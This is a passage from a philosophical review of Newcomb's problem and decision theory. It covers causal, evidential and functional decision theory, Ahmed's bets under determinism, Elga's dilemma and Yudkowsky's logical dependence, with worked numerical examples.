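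Horgan's later work suggests that he took this seriously. *Against Newcomb*, a blog post about Horgan's essays (thiagovscoelho, 2025), reports that he eventually dropped the conditionals and relied on "act-independent knowledge", knowledge that doesn't depend on any evidence about which act the agent will perform. The agent knows in this way that the prediction will match her choice. Horgan set out two arguments about what is in her power. A two-boxer reasons that the million is either there or not. If it is, the agent can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one, and if it isn't, she can get $1,000 or nothing, so taking both is better in either case. A one-boxer reasons that the agent can't make the prediction false, so she can get only a million or a thousand. Horgan couldn't show that rationality requires the one-boxer's argument. He described the problem as a "deep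 antinomy of practical reason", in which two genuine principles of rational choice conflict.

thiagovscoelho objects that nobody could have such knowledge. To know that she will act as predicted, the agent would have to know the prediction and the act, or else know of some mechanism connecting them. If the mechanism bypasses her deliberation, she has no decision to make, and if it leaves her deliberation free, she can't know beforehand that the two will match. The last step seems wrong. People can be confident that tomorrow's weather will match a good forecaster's report without having seen the report or knowing the weather. The predictor's earlier subjects deliberated freely too, and it was right about 99% of them.

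John Martin Fischer claimed that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking conditionals and still rely on dominance. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, replied that Fischer's argument is ingenious but fails. If Carlson is right, a two-boxer has to hold the past fixed.

A few writers have built theories on the opposite assumption. William Lane Craig's *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987) defends taking one box and links this to the view that God's foreknowledge depends counterfactually on what people will freely do. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, applies a similar idea to games. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In Fourny's games, the other players would have predicted any such change, so their strategies would not stay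 the same. He discards every outcome that gives a player less than that player could have guaranteed, then repeats this with the remaining outcomes.

Fourny illustrates it with a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A player can guarantee 1 by defecting, which rules out the two outcomes that include a 0. In the remaining outcomes, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, which rules out mutual defection, so both players cooperate. The example clearly shows what follows if predictions depend on choices, but it doesn't show that anyone should suppose they do. Fourny himself notes that the players reach the same result merely by believing that they predict each other perfectly, even if the belief is false, so the result is poor evidence that their predictions depend on their choices.

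### Causes as means to ends

If each side's conditionals already include its view of what to hold fixed, the case for giving causation priority needs some other support. Fernandes, in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, thinks we need to explain why effects are what matter in a choice, even though most people find it obvious. Lewis's rules for comparing possible worlds, for example, give great weight to perfect matches with the actual past and little or none to approximate ones, and he chose them because they produce the usual causal judgements. Fernandes imagines a man who uses different rules and announces that he would float if he jumped out of a window. Telling him that his way of evaluating conditionals is non-standard isn't enough, because he needs a reason to care about the standard way.

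She makes a similar complaint about James Woodward's interventionist account. Woodward says causal relations are useful because people can exploit them for control. But he explains both causal relations and control in terms of interventions, and Fernandes thinks this circle is too small to explain anything. She also says he doesn't show that ordinary human decisions meet his technical conditions for an intervention.

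Some philosophers start instead with how people use causal knowledge. In *General Propositions and Causality* (1929), Frank Ramsey traced the difference between cause and effect to the situation of someone deliberating. Onlookers, and later the agent, may treat an act as a sign of something in the past, but Ramsey thought that while the agent is still deciding, the act bears only on the future for them.

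Peter Menzies and Huw Price developed this into a theory in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993). On their account, one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. They measured effectiveness by probabilities calculated as if the agent's act had no causes of its own. By this test, the barometer's reading does not cause storms, since storms are just as common after people move the needle at will as when they leave it alone.

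In Newcomb's problem, taking one box loses its advantage if coin tosses determine the choices, as in the earlier example of 10,000 people. So taking one box is not a means of getting a million when the choice is treated as a fresh start. But suppose the predictor had still been right 99% of the time, with no way of working out how the coins would land. A scientist who saw these results would have good reason to suspect that the choices influenced the contents of the boxes, even though the choices came later. A defender of the agency theory could then recommend taking two boxes in the first case and one in the second.

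The most common objection to the agency theory is that it is circular, because "bringing about" is already a causal notion. Menzies and Price answered that people learn what it is to bring something about from their own experience of acting, much as they learn what red is by seeing red things, so they don't need a prior theory of causation. This is a plausible account of how children get the concept, but it does less to show that what they have experienced isn't a causal relation.

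Another objection is that causes existed long before agents did, and that no agent could use the friction between continental plates as a means to an earthquake. Menzies and Price replied that such events resemble events people can control, such as those in a laboratory model. Woodward has objected that we must already know that the model and the earthquake are causally alike. To account for causes that existed before agents, Menzies and Price compared causation to colour. A flower in an empty field can be red because it would look red to a normal observer. Similarly, the theory concerns what an agent could do, whether or not one exists.

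Fernandes wants to tie causation to deliberation while keeping causation fully objective. She proposes that A is a cause of B if and only if an agent's deciding on A, in proper deliberation and for the sake of B, would be good evidence of B. Tamsin's taking her umbrella is a cause of her staying dry because her deciding to take it in order to stay dry would be good evidence that she will stay dry. Since the test concerns what would be true if someone deliberated, causes can exist without anyone deliberating. The account also explains why people want to know about causes, since this knowledge leads them to decisions that are evidence of what they seek.

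Newcomb's problem challenges Fernandes's appeal to "proper" deliberation. People who take one box usually do so to get the million, and 99% of them get it, so their decisions look like excellent evidence of the outcome they seek. Without some further condition, her account would count taking one box as a cause of the million. Fernandes holds that when agents deliberate properly, their decisions are never evidence for past outcomes that they seek, and she traces this to asymmetries of evidence and entropy in the physical world. A one-boxer can accept that deliberation normally works this way and still ask why someone facing a proven predictor should deliberate like that. If the answer were that only the effects of an act matter, the account would assume what it was supposed to explain.

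### The coin and the crystal ball

Price later argued that causation and evidence never really come apart for a deliberator. In Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, the argument begins with Lewis's views about chance. According to Lewis's Principal Principle, a person who knows the chance of an event should normally be confident in it to the same degree:

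P(event | its chance is x, and E) = x

Here E is any other evidence that is "admissible". Lewis made an exception for evidence that comes more directly from the outcome, such as the report of a reliable crystal ball. If the ball shows tomorrow's fair coin landing tails, someone who trusts the ball should expect tails, although the chance is still one half.

Now suppose the evidence depends on what the agent does. She will get $1,000 if a fair coin lands heads, and she may also take an extra dollar today. Taking the dollar has no effect on the coin, but she has found that the coin lands heads 99% of the time for people who leave the dollar and 1% of the time for people who take it. Taking the dollar has the higher expected value if she goes by the chances ($501 against $500), but leaving it has the higher expected value if she goes by the evidence ($990 against $11). This is Newcomb's problem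 with a future coin in place of a sealed box, and Price regards Newcomb problems in general as cases of inadmissible evidence that is conditional on the act. He argues that in such decisions, letting this evidence overrule the chances, as Lewis allowed, amounts to following EDT, which Lewis rejected.

To remove the tension, Price adapts Ned Hall's proposal about chance, which is roughly to count all evidence as admissible. If a trustworthy crystal ball shows tails, then the chance of tails was never one half, and the chances in that case are strange. Price treats causation the same way. If leaving the dollar really is good evidence of heads for someone deciding whether to leave it, then leaving it is a cause of heads, however odd that seems. CDT and EDT then agree, recommending one box in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem and two boxes in realistic ones. *"Click!" Bait for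 Causalists* also suggests that people may have misjudged the causal facts in Newcomb problems, which would explain why the two theories seem to disagree.

Price anticipates the objection that this is a verbal trick, since relabeling an irrational act won't make it rational. He replies that if it is part of the nature of causation that causal beliefs constrain a deliberator's expectations, there is no mystery about why causes matter in decisions, just as there is none about why chances matter in betting. That is an advantage over treating causation as a brute fact that happens to deserve attention. But the proposal is hardly neutral about the supernatural cases. There, the evidence determines what the agent should do, and the causal facts have to fit that verdict. A two-boxer who accepts the proposal has given up the traditional position on those cases.

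### News from the future

Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, defends CDT without redefining causation. He uses "foreknowledge" to mean knowledge of future events that is caused by those events, as when an oracle sees what is going to happen and reports it. Lewis thought such cases were "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Gallow thinks they pose no new problem for CDT, although some versions handle them badly.

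Lewis's own version is one of these. As Gallow interprets it, it evaluates what an act would bring about by the objective chances at the time of choice. Suppose the oracle has reported that a fair coin will land tails, and an agent can win $3 by betting on heads or $2 by betting on tails. Since each outcome has a chance of one half, betting on heads is worth $1.50 and betting on tails is worth $1.00, so she would bet on heads while sure that she will lose. She avoids this mistake if she holds fixed how the coin will land, on the grounds that her bet doesn't influence it. Betting on heads is then worth nothing and betting on tails is worth $2. CDT can therefore use foreknowledge, as long as the agent still relies on it when she considers what her act would do.

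This doesn't help Price's side with the extra dollar, because the dollar doesn't influence the coin either. Gallow would attribute the temptation to leave the dollar to what he calls an illusion of control. He describes two boxes, Lefty and Righty, with identical contents. Each holds $100 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take Lefty, and $10 if it foresaw Righty. By the evidential formula, Lefty is worth $90 more, so an agent who followed it would pay up to $90 to take Lefty instead of Righty. A friend who could see into the boxes would think she was wasting her money, whatever they contained. The agent controls what she has reason to believe about the contents, and mistakes this for control over the contents themselves.

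The friend's view is persuasive, but it still relies on causation. A friend of the moviegoer who foresees that her windshield will be intact would be foolish to tell her to keep her $10, since it will be intact only because she pays. Even though he is well informed, he still has to ask what would happen if she acted differently. He should treat the contents of Lefty and Righty as fixed, but not the windshield, and a causal decision theorist will say this is because she can affect only the windshield.

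Gallow discusses a harder case from unpublished work by Roberts. Santa has left two gifts, one for the agent and one for her sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent has a decorative sticker to put on either gift, and an oracle tells her that the gift with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy. An evidential decision theorist puts the sticker on her own gift. Roberts agrees with that choice, and infers that it causes Santa to have given her the toy. Gallow rejects the inference. He argues that the agent's future choice helped to cause the oracle's report, and the report may have influenced the choice, so the choice is part of its own causal past and she can't hold all of that past fixed. He admits that it is tempting to hold the report fixed, because people usually hold fixed whatever influenced their choice. He tells her to suppose instead that nothing earlier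 influenced her choice. If she then moved the sticker, the toy would stay where it was and the oracle would have reported something else, so the sticker makes no difference to who gets the toy.

A numerical example supports him. Suppose 1,000 children each get a toy or coal with equal probability, and each puts a sticker on their own gift or their sister's at random, whatever the oracle tells them. About 500 stickers end up on toys, and the oracle tells those children so. Of these children, the 250 or so who put the sticker on their own gift all get the toy, and the 250 or so who put it on their sister's all get coal. Among all 1,000 children, however, those with the sticker on their own gift get the toy no more often than the rest. The stickers don't affect who gets a toy, and the correlation appears only because the oracle's message picks out certain children.

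The case is less clear if every child uses the message as an evidential decision theorist would. A child who hears that the sticker will be on the toy puts it on her own gift, and one who hears that it will be on the coal puts it on her sister's. A child whose own gift contains coal would therefore make either message false. If the oracle says nothing to such children, half of all the children still get coal, and Gallow's verdict stands. But if the oracle speaks to every child, is never wrong, and somehow no child who would follow the message ever gets coal, then being a child who would follow it does seem to make a difference to what Santa left under the tree, and Price could reasonably call that strange causation.

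## If the past and the laws determine a choice, what can a deliberator suppose?

Causal decision theorists tell an agent to hold fixed whatever her choice doesn't influence, including the past and presumably the laws of nature. But if the laws are deterministic, they and the exact state of the world long before her birth together settle what she will choose. She can't consistently suppose a different choice while holding both fixed. Wolfgang Schwarz raises this problem in a blog post, *Decision-making under determinism*. An agent has no more control over the laws than over what her twin did yesterday, so a causal decision theorist seems to have the same reason to hold both fixed.

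Suppose Ana lowers her arm and wonders what would have happened if she had raised it. She could keep the laws and imagine a different past. The laws are deterministic in both directions of time, so two histories that obey them and differ now also differ at every other moment. She would therefore have to imagine a world that was already slightly different in 1900. She could instead keep the past and imagine different laws, under which the same past leads to a raised arm. Or she could keep the past and imagine that the actual laws fail once, briefly, just before her arm moves.

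### Small miracles

David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals gives the last of these answers. Ahmed (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory is False*, illustrates it with Richard Nixon's washing machine. To work out what would happen if Nixon pressed the start button, which he hasn't, Lewis would keep the whole past up to a moment before, let one extra neuron fire in Nixon's brain so that he presses it, and let the actual laws take over from there. The clothes are ready an hour later. Lewis called the extra firing a small miracle, meaning only that it breaks the laws of the actual world. In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), he denied that this gives anyone supernatural powers. If Ana had raised her arm, an earlier event would have broken a law, but her act wouldn't have caused that event.

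An intervention on a causal graph breaks a single connection, as Lewis's miracle does. When a causal decision theorist cuts the arrow from disposition to choice in Newcomb's problem, everything earlier stays as it was and the other connections work normally.

A real experimenter can toss a coin to decide who takes which boxes without breaking any laws of nature, since the coin and the experimenter have physical pasts of their own. An agent thinking about her own act can't appeal to such an outsider. If the graph includes every detail that goes into her choice, cutting the arrow means supposing a miracle, but with a coarser graph it needn't. In the earlier example, one person in a hundred acted against disposition, presumably because of details that the graph leaves out. Someone disposed to take one box can therefore suppose, without any breach of the laws, that some of those details were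 different and she takes both boxes, while her disposition, the prediction and the money stay the same. This works as long as the payoffs don't depend on those details, but Ahmed designed two bets in which they do.

### A bet on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory is False*, Billy offers Suzie two bets on a statement P. She takes one by raising her hand and the other by lowering it. P says that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

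| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Lower hand | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Suzie is certain that determinism is true. If she raises her hand, the past didn't determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1.

CDT seems to recommend raising it. P depends only on how the world was in 10 million BC and on which laws actually hold, and a miracle a moment before she acts would change neither. So P would be true if she raised her hand exactly when it would be true if she lowered it. With p as her credence in P, the causal formula gives:

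U(raise) = $10 × p − $1 × (1 − p) = $11 × p − $1

U(lower) = $1 × p − $10 × (1 − p) = $11 × p − $10

By CDT's formula, raising is worth $9 more whatever p is, so CDT appears to rank a certain loss above a certain gain. This happens because the formula gives weight to the $10 prize, which Suzie could win only if something broke the laws. Ahmed concludes that raising her hand amounts to betting at ten to one that the laws will fail within five minutes, even though she is certain that they won't.

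A two-boxer might answer that this is just Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor. Ahmed replies that many thoughtful people would take both boxes even then, whereas everyone he asked about Suzie's case, in seminars and pubs, preferred to lower the hand. He also says that belief in an infallible predictor is far-fetched, while plenty of sensible people believe in determinism. Schwarz doesn't share Ahmed's judgement, and thinks he sways readers with an informal version in which P is the claim that the past *causes* Suzie to lower her hand. It isn't clear that she has no control over whether that claim is true.

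Another response is that Suzie's act does influence the past. On Menzies and Price's agency theory, lowering her hand might count as a cause of P, and CDT would then recommend lowering it. Ahmed objects that every human act would then be a cause of all the ancient events that determined it, and he doubts that a theory with this result is about causation at all.

He also thinks denying determinism doesn't help. Suppose the laws are chancy, and some statement Q about the remote past is true for 20% of people who raise their hands and 80% of people who lower them. Raising pays $3 if Q is true and costs $1 if it is false, while lowering pays $1 if Q is true and costs $3 if it is false. Raising is $2 better whether or not Q is true, but people who raise their hands lose 20 cents on average and people who lower them gain 20 cents. This version should worry a two-boxer less, because one hand-raiser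 in five wins the $3 without a miracle. The case is an ordinary Newcomb-like problem with a very old common cause.

### A bet on the laws

Ahmed's other bet is about the laws themselves. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, presents it in a simple form. An agent is confident of a deterministic theory, L, and must either affirm it or deny it. She values saying something true at 1 and something false at 0, and cares about nothing else. To put numbers on it, suppose she is 90% confident in L and 80% likely to affirm it, that the two are independent, and that if L is false, it would still be false whatever she said. With Lewis's small miracles, her options look like this:

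| What is actually the case | Probability | If she affirmed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she affirms it | 0.72 | True | True, because L would have an exception |
| L is true and she denies it | 0.18 | False, because L would have an exception | False |
| L is false | 0.10 | False | True |

If L is true and she affirms it, then the actual past and L together determine that she affirms it. If we suppose that she denied it given the same past, we are supposing an exception to L, which would make her denial correct. Affirming L is therefore worth 0.72 and denying it 0.82, so by the causal formula she should deny a theory that she is 90% sure is true.

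The obvious repair is to keep the laws and let the past vary, as Cian Dorr proposed in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016). A different act then goes with a past that differs all the way back, though perhaps very slightly. Kment agrees that this gives the right answer to both of Ahmed's bets, but he offers another bet on which it fails. The payoffs are the same as Billy's, and the statement is that the laws, applied to the world's actual state at noon yesterday, require the agent not to raise her arm. Supposing a different past doesn't affect this statement, because the statement is about yesterday's actual state. If the laws also stay fixed, raising the arm again comes out $9 ahead, although anyone who raises it is sure to lose $1.

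### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proved that no way of supposing an act can do everything a causal decision theorist wants. His proof covers any theory that values an act by its expected payoff on the supposition that the agent performs it. EDT and the standard versions of CDT are theories of this kind, and differ only in how they adjust the agent's probabilities when she supposes the act.

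Let D be a deterministic theory that an agent thinks more likely than not. Let H say that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with D, entails that she now raises her hand. Elga describes two cases. In one, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by not raising it, and she wants only to be right. In the other, she gets a large benefit M if H is true, whatever she does, and a small benefit T if she doesn't raise her hand:

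| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | M | 0 |
| Don't raise hand | M + T | T |

It seems obvious that she should raise her hand in the first case. The second case has the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, so a two-boxer should say she ought not to raise her hand.

Write P_R for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P_N for her probabilities on the supposition that she doesn't. Then the two-boxer is committed to the following:

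P_R(D) ≤ P_R(H) ≤ P_N(H) ≤ P_N(not D)

The first step holds because, if D is true and she raises her hand, the state of the world in 1900 must have been one that leads by D to her raising it. The last step holds because, if H is true and she doesn't raise her hand, D must be false. The middle step comes from the second case, where raising her hand is worth M × P_R(H) and not raising it is worth M × P_N(H) + T. If P_R(H) were even slightly greater than P_N(H), a large enough M would make raising it the better choice. In the first case, endorsing D is worth P_R(D) and denying it is worth P_N(not D). So an agent who sides with the two-boxer in the second case, however large M is, never has reason in the first case to prefer endorsing the theory she believes. EDT avoids the problem by recommending that she raise her hand in both cases.

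Elga also shows that no such way of supposing can hold both D and H fixed for this agent. Supposing that she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is true, and supposing that she doesn't, D can be true only if H is false. If neither supposition changes the probability of D or of H, then D can't be more probable than H or than the negation of H, so D can be at most 50% likely. Elga calls himself a causal decision theorist but doesn't say which of his assumptions to give up.

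Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that the agent needn't use the same probabilities in the two cases. Learning the prizes can change what she expects to do, and therefore what she thinks a good predictor has predicted and the causal value of her acts. In one of Fusco's examples, a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted that the agent would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted that she would go there. If she is 75% confident that she will stay, staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 to her and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. On Brian Skyrms's theory of deliberation, she then becomes more confident that she will stay, which makes staying look better still, until she is certain that she will stay.

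Now change the prizes. The predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it foresaw that she would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus if she goes. Going is better by $5 whatever the predictor foresaw, so she becomes confident that she will go. The same starting probabilities have led to opposite choices and opposite final probabilities. Fusco concludes that Elga has shown only that no single set of probabilities supports both of the verdicts he wants. (Fusco's own theory is more permissive than Skyrms's, and allows any act that still looks best once the agent is sure she will perform it.)

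The reply seems to leave a gap. Elga's chain of inequalities holds for any one set of probabilities, and Fusco accepts its assumptions that supposing an act doesn't change the probability of a past fact like H, and that no supposition makes D true while D's prediction fails. So whatever probabilities the agent finally reaches in the bet on the laws, denying D will be worth at least as much to her as endorsing it, even if she uses other probabilities in the second case. Fusco adds that her approach needn't settle whether the past or the laws would have been different, which may offer a way to resist this conclusion. But the causal formula still requires some probability for D on the supposition that the agent does otherwise.

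### Revising causal decision theory

James Joyce thinks Suzie doesn't face a real decision. When each state she considers already settles what she will do, he argues, she is discovering her act rather than choosing it. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, answer with a case in which each possible past rules out just one of three acts:

| | Past rules out A | Past rules out B | Past rules out C |
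|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Act C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Two acts remain possible whichever past is actual, so the agent has a choice even by Joyce's standard. If she is confident enough that the past rules out A, the causal formula recommends A because of a prize of 100 that nobody can win under the laws of nature. But she will get nothing if she takes A and 10 if she takes B or C.

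Under Sandgren and Williamson's own theory, an agent first strikes out every combination of act and state that she is certain would break the laws. She then adjusts her credences to the states that remain for each act and applies the causal formula. Suzie strikes out winning $10 and losing $10, which leaves −$1 for raising her hand and $1 for lowering it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent strikes out nothing, because a fallible predictor can make a mistake without breaking a law, so she takes both boxes.

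An agent strikes out exactly those outcomes that her act would prove false, so the theory can look like EDT under another name. Sandgren and Williamson reply that she strikes them out because pursuing them is futile, whatever her act is evidence for. It is less clear how sure she has to be. Someone who is only 99% confident that P determines her act can't be certain that winning $10 would break the laws, and if the theory requires certainty, she goes back to raising her hand. Sandgren and Williamson consider a lower threshold and a test of what the agent knows as alternatives to certainty, but they don't choose between the three. As Elga notes, they didn't intend the theory to handle the bet on the laws by itself.

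Kment makes a bigger change. He thinks an agent should hold fixed everything that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the exact past and the laws, and should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with these facts. If the facts leave several acts possible, his theory works like CDT. If they determine her act, it works like EDT, and if she isn't sure whether they do, she takes a weighted average of the two. This handles both of Ahmed's bets. But it implies that someone certain that the past determines her choice should take one box in Newcomb's problem, while someone certain that it doesn't should take both. It is strange that the decision depends on whether neurons are chancy when the predictor is right 99% of the time either way.

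Kment also questions whether agents should aim to cause good outcomes. Suppose you and Mary each have a button, and if either of you presses it today, a government department will improve the world tomorrow. Mary is certain to press hers tonight. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement, but it would have happened anyway, so you have no reason to press. Brian Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) draws a similar lesson from cases where an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Hedden thinks agents should consider what would happen if they acted, whether or not the act would cause it. Under determinism, either the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, and he counts this as relevant to her choice even though her act causes neither. This is already a limited form of parity, because it lets a non-causal dependence guide choice.

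Others want to keep CDT and change the account of counterfactuals. McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, argues that the classic formulation ignores how a counterfactual's meaning shifts with context. If CDT accounted for this, an agent could hold the laws fixed in Elga's first case and the past fixed in his second. Elga had already mentioned this approach, but he asked what the agent should hold fixed when a single decision combines the two cases.

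Gallow wants to say that if the agent had acted differently, no law would have failed and the universe would have begun in the same way. No possible world has the actual initial conditions, obeys the actual laws and contains a different act, so Gallow must give up the idea that supposing an act means considering a possible world in which the agent performs it. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, by Williamson and Sandgren, considers using impossible worlds instead. That would bring CDT closer to FDT, whose defenders also have to make sense of counterpossibles.

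### Does the physical account favour causal suppositions?

The LessWrong participant who doubted logical causation thought that ordinary causes fully explain why a one-boxer wins. But if that explanation is complete and deterministic, a causal decision theorist who considers any act other than the actual one has to suppose something the explanation rules out, whether a miracle, a different past or a cut arrow in the causal graph. So she can't reject logical dependence merely because functional decision theorists do the same.

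She can defend her suppositions in other ways. They depart from the facts at only one point, just before the act. They also fit what happens in experiments where a coin toss decides who does what. And in most decisions the departure is harmless, because the laws allow situations with the same prediction and the same money in which a tiny difference in the agent's brain leads to the other act. Ahmed's bets are exceptions because they pay out on exactly the details that an agent can normally ignore. These are good reasons to use causal suppositions in ordinary life, but they concern what makes a supposition useful to a chooser, which the physical account alone doesn't settle.

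The bets don't show that logical dependence should replace causation either. EDT gives Suzie good advice without relying on logical dependence, because lowering her hand is conclusive evidence for P. FDT gives the same advice only if the state of the world in 10 million BC counts as depending on the output of her decision procedure, which would need to be argued for.

A functional decision theorist's suppositions fit the physical account no better. Suppose two distant copies of a deterministic program both refuse to cooperate. A causal decision theorist needs one small miracle to suppose that one of them cooperates. A functional decision theorist who supposes that both do, and keeps the past intact, needs two miracles, or must suppose that the same program has a different output, which is mathematically impossible. They could instead suppose that the programmer wrote something else, which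 would change both outputs without breaking any law. But if they can change the past that freely, they could also suppose, in the smoking lesion problem, that if they didn't smoke, they would have been born without the gene. They would need a further principle to determine which parts of the past may vary with the choice, and the laws of physics don't supply one.

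## What does logical dependence add when the physical facts are already known?

Functional decision theorists want a prediction to vary with an agent's choice while the agent's genes stay fixed. They distinguish the two by asking which facts reflect the computation that produces the choice. They begin their case for giving computations this role with an argument about belief that involves no choice.

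*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that will both compute 123 × 456. An observer knows the exact physical state of each machine but hasn't done the multiplication. Once she learns that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, she will expect the one on Venus to show the same number, and she can do so before light could have travelled between the planets.

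Nobody would dispute that, but it conflicts with the usual rules for causal graphs. Suppose two events don't influence each other, and an observer knows everything earlier that influences either one. Under those rules, learning about one event should give her no new information about the other, unless she has also seen something they both influence. The observer here knows the starting state of both machines, so seeing 56,088 on Mars should give her no new information about the machine on Venus.

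Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, compares calculators with dice to show what is odd about this. Someone rolls a die, writes the number on two slips, and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. A helper in each place rolls another die and adds the result to the number on the slip. The two sums are correlated. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, for example, the slip must say at least 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. But the correlation disappears for anyone who has read a slip, because the only uncertainty left is about two separate dice. With the calculators, an observer can inspect every transistor and still expect the displays to match.

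Treating the displays as independent would also lead to bad bets. Suppose the calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, will both compute 678 × 987. Someone trustworthy has told the observer that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she thinks the two are equally likely. If she assumed independence, she would give a 25% chance to the Mongolian calculator showing 669,186 and the Neptune one showing 669,168. She would then value a ticket paying $100 for that combination at $25, whereas Yudkowsky wouldn't pay ten cents for it.

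Some statisticians would object that 678 × 987 is a fixed number, so it makes no sense to call either answer 50% likely. Yudkowsky replies that a die roll in a sealed envelope is fixed too. He also imagines forcing someone to choose between being shot if the answer is 669,186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person who can't do the multiplication in time will choose the first, treating her uncertainty about the product much like her uncertainty about the coin. Philosophers use the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about the result of a computation whose inputs and rules are known.

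### A node for the answer

Real machines make mistakes, and a noisy version of the case shows more clearly what is going on. Suppose Nadia knows how to calculate the 5,000th decimal digit of the square root of two but hasn't done so. To her, it is equally likely to be odd or even. Two machines will each calculate the digit and display "odd" or "even". Each has a 0.99 chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The first machine displays "even". Nadia can now work out how confident to be about the digit:

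P(digit is even | first shows "even") = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

The second machine will display "even" if the digit is even and it makes no mistake, or if the digit is odd and it does make one:

P(second shows "even" | first shows "even") = 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802

If Nadia had followed the usual rules and treated the displays as independent, her confidence would have stayed at 0.5. She could test whether 0.5 or 0.9802 is better by repeating the test with 10,000 different digits. If half of them are even, the first machine will display "even" about 5,000 times, and the second will also display "even" in about 4,901 of those cases. So 0.9802 is the right degree of confidence, even though none of the digits could have been different.

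Now suppose Nadia calculates the digit herself and finds that it is even. She should be 99% confident that the second machine will display "even", whatever the first one displayed. The answer screens off one display from the other, just as a common cause would. Yudkowsky therefore proposes to add a node for it to the causal graph:

state of machine 1 → display 1 ← answer → display 2 ← state of machine 2

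He claims that uncertainty about a computation behaves like uncertainty about a cause. Nobody can observe the answer directly, so people learn it from something physical that computes it, such as a pocket calculator, a sheet of paper or their own train of thought. They can then infer what other machines will display. He warns against reading the new arrows as a claim that numbers push electrons around, or that there is "a little Platonic calculation floating out in space".

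The node also accounts for how people treat disagreement. If two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, most people will conclude that the third is faulty. Nadia would be 99% confident that the digit is even if two displays showed "even" and one showed "odd", because the "odd" cancels out one "even".

### When the computation is a person

Yudkowsky applies the argument to a man called Andy whose mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m., an experimenter copies Andy and his surroundings, runs the copy to see whether it takes one box or two, and fills the opaque box accordingly. At 8 a.m., the original Andy chooses. An observer who has a complete record of Andy's state at 7 a.m., but lacks the computing power to predict his choice, still expects Andy and the copy to choose alike.

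This qualifies the earlier result about screening off. In the example of 10,000 people, a person's choice carried no further information about the prediction once their disposition was known, but knowing the disposition meant knowing which choice it favored. Andy's observer knows every physical fact about the common cause without knowing which choice it favors, so she will still learn what is in the box from his choice. The same would be true of Andy himself if he had read the whole record but couldn't run it. With complete physical self-knowledge, he would still face Newcomb's problem, and the evidential and causal formulas would rank his options differently.

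Most imaginable predictors don't run exact copies, and Yudkowsky points out that they don't have to. He recalls the story of Carl Friedrich Gauss, whose schoolteacher told him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw at once that the answer is 5,050, because there are 50 pairs that each add up to 101. His calculation differed from the one his teacher had in mind, but both had to give the same result. Similarly, a predictor could ignore the colour of the walls in Andy's room if it doesn't affect how he decides. For a predictor that is only usually right, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability of error. He admits that this is somewhat ad hoc, because causal graphs don't represent uncertainty about which mathematical statements follow from which very well.

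Yudkowsky stresses that using these graphs to form expectations doesn't commit anyone to a particular way of choosing. So a causal decision theorist can accept the new node, use it to predict what Andy will find in the box, and still think Andy should take both boxes.

### From expecting to choosing

Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent should represent its decision as the output of a computation and choose as though setting that output everywhere the computation runs, including inside any predictor that simulates the agent. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) develops this approach.

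Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation they rely on subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. They define functional decision theory (FDT) by analogy with causal decision theory (CDT), with subjunctive dependence in place of causal dependence.

They also regard causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe writes down what a calculator displays. If it had displayed something else, she would have written something else, so her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. The example doesn't quite fit the definition, because the scribe copies the number without computing anything. The definition seems to cover only logical dependence, with causal dependence as another kind of subjunctive dependence.

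Correlation alone doesn't establish logical dependence. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still have been pink had the Paris one been green. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which also defends FDT, gives the example of a predictor that looks only at eye colour, where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed agent who follows FDT will take both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on how she reasons.

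In the notation used for the other two theories, the rule for FDT is:

W(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | do(F = A)) × D(A & Sᵢ)

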